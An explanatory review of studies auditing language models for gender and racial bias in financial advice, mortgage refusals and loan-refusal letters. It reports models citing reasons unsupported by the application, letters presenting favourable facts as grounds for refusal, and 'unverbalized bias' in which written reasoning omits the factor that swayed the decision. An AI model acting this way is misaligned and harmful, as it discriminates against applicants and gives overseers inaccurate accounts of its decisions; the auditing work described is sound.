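Mahajan describes the keyword differences as small. Some could hardly have been larger, because nearly every answer contains a word such as "job" or "savings account" and so matches the lists that include those words. Recording only whether a word appears also gives a passing mention of shares the same weight as a page of advice about them.

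Advice to women mentioned credit or debt more often, by 8.3 percentage points, which is the most relevant result for lending. Of the 11 topics tested in this part of the dataset, this is the only one where the gender difference remains significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. But the keywords include "loan", "debt" and "repayment", so the count doesn't distinguish advice to borrow from advice to pay off a loan.

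Mahajan also had a language model judge each pair of answers for bias, and it flagged about 96% of the pairs. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of its judgements in a sample of 200. This method found patterns that the topic lists missed. In one pair, both answers counted as employment advice, but the man was told to look for work in retail or hospitality, while the woman's answer suggested training in tailoring, beauty services or handicrafts.

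A rate of 96% is hard to interpret, however, without a placebo comparison of two answers to the same man, because a judge looking for bias might find it there too. The average similarity between men's and women's answers was 0.44, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions, but two answers to one person might score no higher. One of Mahajan's own illustrations also runs against the claimed pattern. The woman's answer suggests a liquid mutual fund, while the man's suggests a simple deposit account to build a habit of saving.

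GPT-4o also estimated each person's finances before and after following the advice. Its average starting estimate was 264,700 rupees for men and 165,400 for women, and its average final estimate was 386,900 for men and 263,600 for women. About 80% of the final gap was therefore already in the starting estimates. A few wealthy profiles also inflated the averages. The median final estimate was 120,000 rupees for men and 100,000 for women.

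The average final gap was 7.9% in the part of the dataset that named each person's district, compared with 46.8% in the part that did not. Mahajan concludes that the model relies more on gender when it lacks geographic information. But age could also explain the difference, because everyone in the part with districts was 25, while people in the other part ranged from 18 to 70, and the gaps were especially large at 70. Among 25-year-olds, the median final gap was 15.4% with a district and 6.7% without one.

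*Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) also found that the results depended on the measure. Answers to real user questions, including questions about investing, showed no large, systematic gender difference in how much information they contained, but the results changed substantially when a language model judged the answers instead. In the investment example, answers to women very often suggested seeking professional advice, which a measure of information content could easily miss.

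### Differences that begin with the question

In real use, men and women also ask different questions. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) collected prompts from 952 American adults and gave them to GPT-5.2. They replaced details such as age, income and savings with those of simulated people, then simulated these people's lives as they followed the advice. Everyone had the same economic luck in each comparison, so the differences came from the prompts and the model's answers.

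Advice based on women's prompts led to $59,890 (about 4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than advice based on men's. The dollar estimate has a wide margin of error and is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence is clearer about the cause, which was a recommended share of risky assets 3.48 percentage points lower. The amount saved was about the same.

Choukhmane and colleagues tested how much of the gender difference in investment advice came from the model by adding a random label, such as "I am a man", to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the difference came from what men and women had written, and one-third from the model's response to the label. If that split held for the whole 3.48-point gap, the label would account for about 1.2 points, close to Foltyn and Olsson's figure.

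The part of the difference that comes from the prompts is harder to call unfair. In the survey, 40% of people mentioned their attitude to risk when they asked about investing, and a cautious answer may be good advice for someone who asks a cautious question. A bank that scored its chatbot's answers to real customers would measure both parts together, and could wrongly attribute to the model differences that came from what the customers asked for.

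Word counts in generated text can also partly reflect what the prompt mentions. Choukhmane and colleagues used a dictionary of 27 topics and found that topics common in the prompts were generally also common in the advice, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But the model also added topics. Easily accessible money, such as an emergency fund, was mentioned by 6% of people and in 83% of the answers.

### Income and implied gender in the same advice

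An older study varied both income and implied gender. Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024), in *Implicit bias in LLMs: Bias in financial advice based on implied gender*, asked GPT-4 how a 30-year-old should invest $150,000. The person earned $41,000, $76,000 or $110,000 and had a job that the model associated with women or men. At the lowest income, for example, the person was a preschool teacher or a construction worker. Each of the six prompts produced 400 answers, which the researchers sorted into 12 kinds of recommendation.

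The model suggested starting or investing in a business in 60.8% of answers for masculine jobs and 29.3% for feminine ones. Debt management appeared in 14.7% and 24.6%, respectively. Answers for low incomes resembled those for feminine jobs in some respects. Debt management appeared in 25.1% of answers at $41,000 and 18.0% at $110,000, while speculative investments such as cryptocurrency rose from 16.3% to 44.5%. Etgar and colleagues think such differences may be reasonable between income levels but not between genders.

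The income comparison is weaker than it looks because each income came with its own pair of jobs. At $41,000 the jobs were teacher and construction worker, and at $76,000 they were nurse and web developer. Advice about insurance and health appeared in 2.4% of answers at the lowest income and about 15% at the two higher incomes, but one job in each of the higher-income pairs was in nursing, so the difference may reflect occupation rather than income.

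A further gender test compared male and female nurses and web developers, all earning $76,000. Describing the person as a man raised business recommendations by 13.6 percentage points, and describing them as a web developer instead of a nurse raised them by 16.6. Gender made no significant difference to insurance and health recommendations, but the job made a difference of 15.4 points. An auditor who used jobs to signal gender would have mistaken that job effect for gender bias.

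Etgar and colleagues also scored how patronizing the wording was. Answers for feminine jobs scored significantly higher, but only by about 2% on average, which a customer would be unlikely to notice. The model's recommendations differed far more.

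## Do models give different reasons for refusing a loan to different groups?

Small open models give different reasons for refusing a mortgage when only the description of the neighbourhood changes from mostly minority to mostly White. There is much less evidence on gender, and the main studies don't compare applicants with different incomes.

Comparing the reasons given for refusals can reveal differences that word scores miss, because word scores measure only vocabulary. Suppose a model writes a refusal letter to Martin Keller that cites excessive debt, and one to Maria Keller that cites excessive debt and incomplete paperwork. Both letters could be polite and free of gendered words, but Maria has one more problem to solve before she can reapply.

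### One application, two neighbourhoods

The audit by Agarwal and colleagues used mortgage applications that lenders in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas had refused in 2023. Each came from a census tract (a small statistical area) where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. The researchers paired each application with a second tract in the same metropolitan area that had a similar relative income and was at least 70% White.

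The prompt included the applicant's income, the loan amount, the debt-to-income ratio and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a share of the property's value. It also included the tract's relative income and the minority share of its population. The model had to approve or refuse the loan. If it refused, it had to pick which of the nine reason codes were "a meaningful factor" in its decision.

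The test used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama with further training in finance. Each model evaluated both versions of all 8,373 applications under four prompts, for a total of 267,936 evaluations.

Agarwal and colleagues call the neighbourhood a proxy for race because the prompt doesn't include the applicant's own race. But the prompt explicitly includes the minority percentage, which is a much plainer signal than a street name or postcode. The prompts don't include the applicant's sex, so the results don't directly measure gender bias.

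This table shows results for the baseline prompt, which had no instruction about fairness. Five states and three minority groups make 15 comparisons for each model.

| Model | Average gap in refusal rate | Comparisons with significantly more refusals in minority areas | Comparisons with significantly more reason codes in minority areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 15 | 14 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 13 | 13 |
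| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 11 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 2 | 12 |

The largest gap in refusal rates was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 54.7% of New York applications with the original Hispanic neighbourhood and 34.0% with the White one. An auditor who looked only at refusal rates would have found a serious problem with this model and almost none with Mistral.

### Why the audit compares only double refusals

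Agarwal and colleagues compared reasons only for applications that a model had refused in both neighbourhoods. Otherwise, a difference in reasons could come from a difference in who was refused.

Suppose a model refuses 100 applications when they come from minority areas, but only 60 of them when they come from White areas. Those 60 are weak, and each gets three reasons, the same ones in both areas. The other 40 are borderline and get one reason each. The average is then 2.2 reasons in minority areas and 3.0 in White areas. Applicants in White areas appear to get longer lists of reasons, although every application refused in both areas got the same list in each.

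The restriction leaves out the applications for which the neighbourhood mattered most. For Hispanic areas in New York, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 204 of 373 applications in the minority version and 127 in the White version. It therefore refused at least 77 applications only in the minority version, and the comparison of reasons excludes all of them. The reasons given for those refusals would be worth reading, because they would show how the model justified rejecting applications that it approved in the White version.

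### Longer lists and unsupported reasons

Mistral refused 20.9% of the New York applications in both the Hispanic-area and White-area versions, but it gave an average of 3.47 reason codes in the Hispanic version and 2.56 in the White version. The published percentages imply that this comparison is based on 78 applications, which received about 71 more codes in total in the Hispanic version. Nearly half of the extra codes were "Other", which Mistral cited for 40 of the 78 applications in the Hispanic version and six in the White version.

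That is an extreme case. The largest difference for Llama-3.1-8B was 2.46 codes against 2.27, or about one extra code for every five applicants.

A longer list of reasons can be better for the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 models on explaining refusals under rules for public benefits and computer access. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough to exclude them. The model mentioned only the assets, so if the family reduced them, they would be refused again. For 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, the person would still be refused after changing everything the explanation cited. Loan decisions often involve more judgement than these rules, but an applicant with three real problems is better off knowing about all three.

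It therefore matters more whether the extra reasons are true than how many there are. In the mortgage audit, many had no support in the prompt. The table gives an example for each of five codes, chosen from those with larger gaps. The percentages are shares of the applications that the model refused in both versions.

| Reason code | Model and minority area | Minority version | White version | Relevant information in the prompt |
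|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic, New York | 39.7% | 25.4% | Same loan-to-value ratio |
| Credit history | Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Black, Georgia | 52.6% | 45.9% | None |
| Insufficient cash | Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Hispanic, Georgia | 50.0% | 19.4% | Nothing about savings |
| Incomplete application | Qwen2.5-7B, Black, Illinois | 78.1% | 66.7% | Same items in both versions |
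| Other | Mistral-7B, Hispanic, New York | 51.3% | 7.7% | Not applicable |

The prompt contained no credit information, yet the model cited credit history in almost half of its refusals in White areas and even more often in Black areas. Apart from this difference between groups, citing credit history without any evidence is a fault in itself, because it would mislead applicants, who might spend months repairing a credit record that the model was never given.

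Collateral is less clear-cut, because a house's location can affect its resale value. But the areas were matched by metropolitan area and relative income, so they differed mainly in the minority share of the population. Treating that share as a risk to the property's value comes close to redlining, the practice of refusing loans in minority neighbourhoods.

The direction of the large gap for insufficient cash is more reliable than its size. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 applications, but Llama-Open-Finance-8B also cited this code significantly more often for minority areas in seven other comparisons.

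Qwen's extra reasons partly replaced a better one, the debt-to-income ratio, which was in the prompt. Qwen cited the ratio in 78.4% of refusals for Black areas in Illinois, compared with 83.3% for the White versions, although the ratio was the same in both.

### What happens when the prompt asks for fairness

Agarwal and colleagues also tried adding one of three instructions to the prompt. The first told the model to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and not to discriminate. The second told it to use only the applicant's finances and ignore the neighbourhood's demographics. The third told it to act as a fair-lending examiner and warned that any influence from neighbourhood demographics would be illegal.

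The table shows the average gap in refusal rates under each prompt, in percentage points. The last column gives the number of comparisons, out of 60 across all four models, in which "Other" was significantly more common for minority areas.

| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | More "Other" in minority areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 20 |
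| Comply with the Act | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 15 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 29 |

None of the instructions reduced the gap in all four models. Telling models to ignore the neighbourhood worked best and more than halved the gap for Llama-3.1-8B. The examiner role increased the gap in three models.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that instructions to be fair make "Other" more unequal. Their detailed results support this for the instruction to comply with the Act and for the examiner role, but not for the instruction to ignore the neighbourhood, where the count fell from 20 to 15. These counts are only a rough guide, because a comparison can gain or lose significance when the number of double refusals changes.

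Qwen's results show why the content of the codes matters as well as their number. When instructed to comply with the Act, Qwen gave applicants in Black areas of Illinois an average of 4.39 codes, compared with 5.21 in the White versions. By number of codes, the minority versions fared better, but Qwen cited "Other" in 68.1% of them and 41.7% of the White ones, and it cited most of the specific codes less often for minority areas. Those applicants therefore learned less about what to fix. A lender that passed on "Other" without explanation would also risk breaching its duty to give specific reasons.

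Without any instruction, Llama-3.1-8B cited credit history about equally often in both versions. But when told to ignore neighbourhood demographics, it cited credit history more often for minority areas in 10 of 15 comparisons. In Illinois, the rate was 56.8% for the Asian-area version and 44.3% for the other.

A lender could avoid much of this by leaving the minority percentage out of the prompt instead of including it and asking the model to ignore it. The audit didn't test that option. Names and addresses would be harder to leave out, since a lender may need them in the file.

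The results for the added instructions are less reliable than the baseline results. Agarwal and colleagues used one fixed chat format for all four models instead of the format each model had learned in training. This may have changed how strongly the system message, which contained the added instruction, affected the models' output.

Other limitations affect the whole audit. Public mortgage data don't include credit scores, savings or length of employment. Without these details, the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a full file. About 53% of the eligible applications from Hispanic areas in Texas had no suitable White match. No human reviewed the models' decisions, and the researchers didn't test the larger commercial models that lenders are more likely to use.

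### How human lenders' reasons differ

Human lenders also report different reasons for different racial groups, though the differences are not always in the same direction as the models'. Horowitz, Ky and Starling (2024), in *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don’t explain racial disparities*, analysed confidential mortgage records from 2018 to 2021 for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. They had no counterfactual pairs, so they used a regression to adjust for loan size, loan-to-value ratio, and applicants' incomes, credit scores and debt-to-income ratios.

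After this adjustment, lenders cited "Other" 10.0% more often for refused Black applicants than for refused White ones, 15.8% more often for Asian applicants and 21.1% more often for Latino applicants. These are relative differences, so 10% more would be a rise from 15 refusals in 100 to 16.5, for example. The models in the mortgage audit that showed a difference in "Other" at baseline showed it in the same direction.

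Lenders cited collateral as a reason for refusal 14.2% less often for Black applicants and 5.6% less often for Latino applicants than for similar White applicants, while three of the four models cited it more often for minority areas. The models therefore weren't simply copying lenders' habits, although the comparison is loose because the study of lenders looked at the applicant's race and the study of models looked at the neighbourhood's racial makeup.

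The mortgage audit also compared the models' codes with the real lender's codes for the same application. It used the Jaccard similarity, the number of codes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lender cited only the debt-to-income ratio and the model cited that ratio, collateral and "Other", the similarity is one third.

The average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, which Agarwal and colleagues call poor alignment. The scores were low partly because the models gave more reasons than lenders did. Horowitz and colleagues found that lenders gave a single reason for about 85% of refusals, and never more than four, while the models gave between 2.2 and 6.0 on average. A model that gives five reasons can't score above 0.2 against a lender that gave one, even if its list includes the lender's reason. The CFPB's official interpretation also says that giving applicants more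 than four reasons is "not likely to be helpful".

How similarity changes between neighbourhoods is more informative. For three of the models, similarity to the lender's reasons was slightly lower in the minority version, by 0.008 to 0.023 on average. The reasons these models added for minority areas were therefore mostly not ones the lender had given for that applicant.

### Letters that explain another model's decision

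In many lending systems, a conventional model will make the decision, and the language model will explain it to the applicant without choosing the reasons. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) studied this arrangement with four datasets. One contains loan applications from Germany in the 1970s, and the others cover employees in Saudi Arabia, school students in Portugal and law students in the United States.

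For the loan data, the researchers trained a conventional model to predict bad credit risk without using sex, age or foreign-worker status. They selected 100 applicants the model would refuse, 60 men and 40 women. They used a standard method called SHAP to estimate how far each fact about an applicant had pushed the prediction towards approval or refusal. Five language models received the three most influential facts and the applicant's profile, and wrote a letter of up to 250 words explaining the refusal.

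The SHAP values show which facts had the most influence and in which direction, so the researchers could check whether each letter reported them correctly. They also recorded which other facts the letters mentioned and measured how positive the wording was.

To find the source of any difference between groups, they produced each letter with the applicant's protected characteristics stated, with them left out, and with one of them changed. This allows five comparisons, shown here for sex:

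| Letters compared | What differs | What a difference reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Women's and men's, with sex stated | Stated sex and the rest of the profile | The total gap |
| Women's and men's, with sex left out | The rest of the profile | A gap that remains when the model can't see sex |
| The same woman's, with sex stated and left out | Whether the prompt states her sex | The effect of disclosure |
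| The same woman's, described as a woman and as a man | Stated sex | The effect of the label |
| Women's described as men, and actual men's | The rest of the profile | The effect of the profile when the labels match |

A counterfactual pair such as Maria and Martin Keller changes only the label, so it would miss a gap that comes from women's different finances. Comparing real women's and men's letters would find that gap but wouldn't show whether the label or the finances had caused it.

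### What the German loan letters show about sex

The study found 59 significant differences across all datasets, models and comparisons. Seven came from the loan data. Only two of those seven concerned sex, and neither came from the label itself.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly identified the main reason for the refusal in 90% of men's letters but only 65% of women's. It tended to put the applicant's current account first, regardless of the SHAP values. The account was the main factor for 57% of the men and 38% of the women, so this tendency produced more mistakes for women. This resembles disparate impact. A woman whose main problem was the length of the loan might be told to improve her bank balance, and a word score would not detect the mistake.

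The other difference was in tone. Ministral-14b, a small model from the French company Mistral AI, wrote less positive letters from women's profiles even when the prompt described the women as men. On a scale from −1 to 1, these letters scored 0.03 on average, compared with 0.12 for letters about actual men. Women in the sample were more often overdrawn, and the model tended to describe this harshly, in one letter as "a red flag", but most of the gap remained unexplained.

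That second result depends on a word list, and word lists can be unreliable for financial text. This one came from research on product reviews and counts "risk" as negative. The loan letters used "risk" 2.4 times each on average, usually because the prompt described the predicted outcome as bad credit risk.

Stating the applicant's sex had no significant effect on the loan letters from any of the five models. This is mildly reassuring, but with only 40 women the study could easily have missed a small effect. Some of the positive findings may also be false positives, because Van den Bulck and colleagues corrected for multiple tests within small batches and not across the whole study. The result for GPT-4o-mini was only just significant, though it has a plausible explanation in the model's tendency to put the account first.

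Age, also a prohibited basis in American lending, did affect tone. When the researchers changed the stated age of applicants aged 30 or over to 25, GPT-4o-mini's average tone fell from 0.04 to −0.03.

### Errors that sound reasonable

In 86% of the mistakes about direction across the four datasets, the letter presented a fact that had counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these mistakes plausible falsehoods. In the German data, for example, a "critical" credit history could count in an applicant's favour, because many approved borrowers had one. When this fact or either of two similar ones was favourable, GPT-4o-mini never described it correctly, whereas GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in at least 80% of cases.

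An error of this kind defeats the purpose of a refusal letter. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), American lenders must give the true reasons for a refusal, partly because they could otherwise hide discrimination behind an innocuous reason. Nobody intended to hide anything here, but the applicant would still receive the wrong reason.

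Leaving protected characteristics out of the prompt didn't eliminate these errors, and sometimes made them worse. In the Saudi employment data, GPT-4o-mini stated 95.6% of facts about women correctly when the prompt included their protected characteristics and 84.2% when it didn't. The model sometimes replaced an employee's true details with more typical ones and then based its explanation on them.

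Hiding the characteristics did improve the content of the letters. Among the law school rejection letters that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, 38% of those to non-white applicants and 12% of those to White applicants included a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role. Changing the non-white applicants' stated race to White reduced their figure to 10%. Because the letters had a word limit, the disclaimers left less room for explanation. Letters to non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important facts when the prompt stated their race, and 28.0% when it didn't. A score based on wording might flag the disclaimer or count it as reassuring, but it wouldn't detect the facts the disclaimer displaced.

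The two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant differences between groups when the prompts left out protected characteristics. This is the study's most promising setup for a lender, although the study used only one prompt template and one letter per applicant in each condition.

### Do women get longer explanations?

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested gender more directly by telling five models the decision and asking them only to explain it. The prompts covered hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments, and the two versions of each differed only in the person's name or description. Explanations about women were 17.3 words longer on average and contained about 1.25 more distinct points, but they were no more positive in tone.

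The paper's main result is much stronger but less informative. Veldanda tested whether the size of the difference between paired explanations, ignoring its direction, was greater than zero. Almost any two texts differ somewhat, so this test would give a significant result even if gender made no consistent difference. Having the model explain the same decision for two different men would have shown how much of the difference was ordinary variation.

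The result for length is more informative because it shows which gender received the longer explanation, but it is still weak. Women received the longer or more elaborate explanation in about 60% of 105 pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The paper has 25 such results, and about one would reach significance by chance. Only 25 of the 105 pairs concerned credit, and Veldanda doesn't report gender results for them separately. A longer explanation could also be more helpful or more critical, and a word count doesn't show which.

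A larger study of loans could use a check from research on hiring. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) compares the adjectives that models use in their rationales for male and female versions of about 2,480 résumés. In one analysis, the researchers removed from both rationales any adjective that appeared in only one version of the résumé, so that merely repeating the résumé's wording wouldn't count as a difference.

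### What a reason code leaves out

Fixed reason codes make refusals easy to compare because two refusals either share a code or don't. Coding removes harmless differences in phrasing, which can add a lot of noise to word counts. But coding also removes the facts behind each reason, and those facts can be discriminatory.

In Ms Keller's case, the model wrote that her family commitments made a return to full earnings uncertain, and coded this as "employment history". It could have used the same code for Martin if it had written that his seasonal contracts made his earnings uncertain. The mortgage audit's method would then count the two refusals as identical.

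The audit also provides less information about "Other" than real lending records do. Real lenders must add a short description when they choose that code, and Horowitz and colleagues searched those descriptions. More than a quarter referred to a programme or product, or contained the word "ineligible". Some of the rest added little beyond the fact that the lender didn't grant credit on the requested terms. The models in the audit had to answer with code numbers alone, so we can't tell what "Other" stood for in Mistral's 40 refusals from Hispanic areas of New York.

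Letters keep these details but are harder to compare. Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model to extract the facts from each letter, and 94 of the 100 extractions checked by hand were fully correct. The study's accuracy measures also require an independent record of why the system refused the loan. SHAP values provided that record because a separate model had made the decision. When a language model makes the decision itself, as in the mortgage audit, there is no such record.

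An auditor could combine the two methods by asking the model for a code and a sentence explaining it. The auditor could then compare the codes for Maria and Martin Keller to see whether the model cited the same kind of problem for both, and read the explanations to see whether it attributed that problem to a contract or to a child.

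## Can the text look fair when the loan decision is not?

Comparing the reasons a model gives Maria and Martin Keller helps only if those reasons reflect what drove the decision, and sometimes they don't. In one large test, several models approved women slightly more often than men with the same finances but rarely cited sex in their written reasoning. Other systems return a decision without any reasoning, so there is no text to score.

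### Unverbalized bias

An unverbalized bias is a factor that shifts a model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite in its stated reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as an unverbalized bias if changing it shifts decisions in a consistent direction and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changes.

For the first condition, they count the counterfactual pairs in which only one version gets the loan. If the model approves only the woman in b pairs and only the man in c pairs, the test statistic is

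(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

With 30 pairs for women and 10 for men, the statistic is 400 ÷ 40 = 10, a result that chance would produce about twice in a thousand tests. That would normally pass the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers test many factors at once, so they divide the threshold by the number of factors. With 100 factors it drops to 0.05%, and a split of 30 to 10 would not be significant.

For the second condition, another language model reads the reasoning for both versions of each pair in which the decision changed. The reasoning counts as citing a fact if it uses the fact to justify the decision or dismisses it, for example by saying that sex was "not a factor". Only repeating a fact from the application doesn't count.

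Seven models released in 2025 did the loan task, which has 2,500 synthetic applications, and reasoned step by step before each decision. One language model read 30 sample applications and suggested factors that might sway a biased officer, so the researchers didn't choose the factors in advance. Another language model rewrote the applications to add or remove each factor.

Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 percentage points (GPT-4.1) to 2.8 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and cited sex rarely enough to meet the second condition. Gemma 3 27B cited sex too often to meet it, and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant gender difference. Three models also favoured applications in fluent English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, which could disadvantage immigrants.

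The published 95% intervals for the gender effects in GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast include zero, but they are too wide because the researchers ignored the pairing and treated the data as two unrelated groups. The paired test is a better guide. In five repeat runs with Gemma 3 12B, the method found a gender effect every time and never found contradictory biases.

The sizes of the biases are less certain than their direction. Arcuschin and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because strict thresholds exclude borderline effects. That is a good reason to think they missed some biases, but they may have overestimated the ones they found. They calculate that their design reliably detects only differences of about four or five points, and a smaller effect is more likely to pass a strict test when chance has inflated it.

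In one published pair of loan applications that differed only in race, Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor with a credit score of 567 and a reported income of $156,564, wants a motorcycle loan. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it, with a rationale that described the income as implausible for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan, and the rationale described the same income as strong. Either rationale would pass a review by itself. It is reasonable to question such a high income for a janitor, but unfair to do so for only one of two otherwise identical applicants.

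### How far to trust the method

The second condition depends on GPT-5 mini, the language model that reads the reasoning. Two of the researchers labelled 100 samples by hand, and GPT-5 mini matched their consensus on 84. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67, compared with 0.74 between the two researchers. In most of its errors, GPT-5 mini reported a mention that the researchers didn't see. Such errors make the method miss unverbalized biases, which is safer than reporting ones that don't exist.

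The researchers also gave one model hidden preferences on purpose. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden preferences. In those 34 cases, the model acted on a preference that its reasoning mostly left out. The method also correctly set aside all 40 preferences that the model stated openly.

This method is weak at detecting indirect references to sex. If a model refused Ms Keller because of her "family commitments" and approved an otherwise identical man, GPT-5 mini might record that the model hadn't cited sex, though a human reader would probably see the connection. Some unverbalized biases may therefore leave a clue in the text that a search for gendered words would miss.

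Arcuschin and colleagues also warn about confounds, meaning unintended differences between the two versions of an application. A quality check removed 20% of the suggested loan factors because of confounds, but some flawed pairs probably remained. The apparent direction of a bias can also be misleading, for example if female names tend to appear with stereotypically female jobs.

### Why a score on the reasoning would miss it

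Methods that score each text separately, such as word lists and bias filters, are unlikely to flag the reasoning in these cases, because it discusses debt, income and credit scores, as it should.

Comparing the texts about women with those about men would help only slightly. Suppose refusals contain an average of five words of doubt and approvals contain one. If women's approval rate is two percentage points higher, their texts will contain 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 fewer words of doubt on average. Ordinary variation between texts could easily hide a difference that small, and even a statistically significant result would only reflect the gap already visible in the approval rates. Comparing only pairs with the same decision, as in the mortgage audit of reason codes, would leave out every pair in which sex changed the outcome.

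A model could even score worse for mentioning demographics openly. Grok 4.1 Fast comments on applicants' demographics far more often than the other models, and in loan decisions it sometimes describes them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Counting demographic words would probably make its reasoning look more biased than GPT-4.1's, although both models favoured women by about two points.

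A model's written reasoning still mentions most of the factors that affect these decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which its developer trained to reason at length, with a standard model built on the same base. Each model cited about 97% of the factors that significantly affected its loan decisions. Each left three uncited, and five of those six concerned race, ethnicity or sex. Training in reasoning therefore didn't make the model more likely to cite such factors.

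### Race in mortgage decisions

Some audits test only decisions, not reasoning. The most detailed ones on mortgages concern race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, whether to approve each application and what interest rate to offer, and told it to write nothing else.

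A later version by the same team, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026), describes the design. The researchers took 1,000 real applications and gave each a stated race, Black or White, and one of three credit scores. They repeated the test with names and cities in place of the stated race. The table shows how much worse applicants fared when their stated race, name or city signaled that they were Black. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

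| How the prompt signalled race | Lower approval rate | Higher interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points | 35 basis points |
| Name | 1.3 points | 10 basis points |
| City with a large Black population | 0.3 points (not significant) | 6 basis points |

According to Bowen and colleagues, a Black applicant would need a credit score about 120 points higher than a White applicant's to have the same chance of approval. The figure is large partly because credit scores had little effect on the model's approval decisions. Raising the score by 61 points, one standard deviation in the experiment, increased the approval rate by only 4.3 percentage points, so it would take about two such increases to offset the racial gap of 8.5 percentage points. Credit scores had more effect on the interest rates the model set, and a Black applicant would need a score only about 30 points higher to get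 the same rate as a White applicant.

Lenders are unlikely to tell a model an applicant's race, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge, so the smaller gaps for names and cities better reflect real use. Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap for stated race but left an interest-rate gap of about 14 basis points, which an audit of approvals alone would have missed.

Bowen and colleagues also compared the model with human lenders, using 1,000 loans that lenders had made. After adjustment for credit score and the two main debt ratios, lenders had charged Black borrowers about 3 basis points more, which wasn't a significant difference. For the same borrowers, the model recommended about 43 basis points more when the prompt stated their race. When it didn't, the gap was about 6 points and not significant. Black borrowers were not significantly more likely to fall behind on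 their payments. Because the sample contains only approved loans, it can't show whether human lenders refused Black applicants unfairly.

Open models show similar gaps. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 197 simulated mortgage applicants, again allowing only numeric or yes-or-no answers. When given full financial details, the models recommended interest rates that were, on average, between 5 and 32 basis points higher for Black applicants. In four of the five models, the gap was larger than the roughly 6.5 basis points that Popick had earlier found among human lenders after adjusting for similar details.

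The average gap can be small even when many individual recommendations differ. Cook and Kazinnik replaced the stated race with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, which has very few Black students. The average gap in Mistral's recommendations fell to 1 basis point, but its recommended rate still differed for 21 of the 197 applicants. Brigham Young is also a Mormon university, so religion may explain some of these differences.

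### What other audits find about gender

Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage decisions for men and women. The model did penalise applicants described as Black, so a bias on one characteristic doesn't imply a bias on another.

*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models on real loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. It measured the gap between men's and women's approval rates, both among all applicants and among those whom the data recorded as deserving a loan. In the results selected here, a positive number means that women did worse, and 0.10 is a gap of ten percentage points.

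| Model and data | All applicants | Deserving applicants |
|---|---|---|
| FinMA-7B-full, Germany | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9b, United States | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it, United States | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B, all three countries | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random guessing, Germany | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Random guessing, United States | 0.04 | 0.35 |

FinMA-7B-full has extra training on financial data, which Azime and colleagues suggest may amplify historical gender bias. But random guessing, which can't favour anyone, produced gaps at least as large in Germany. The groups in the test data were evidently small enough for chance to create large gaps, so this table is weak evidence of gender bias in any of the models.

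The zeros don't establish fairness either. A model that approves or refuses everyone has no gender gap, and Azime and colleagues report that the models often did one or the other. The study also compared real groups of men and women instead of counterfactual pairs, so differences in their finances could affect the gaps.

Models can also influence who hears about a loan. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, had two models rate how well an advert matched a search query. They kept the advert the same and changed the group named in the query. GPT-4o rated an advert for personal loans of up to $100,000 as a "good" match for males in all ten attempts, but only as "fair" for females in all ten. For small loans, it chose "good" eight times for males and never for females.

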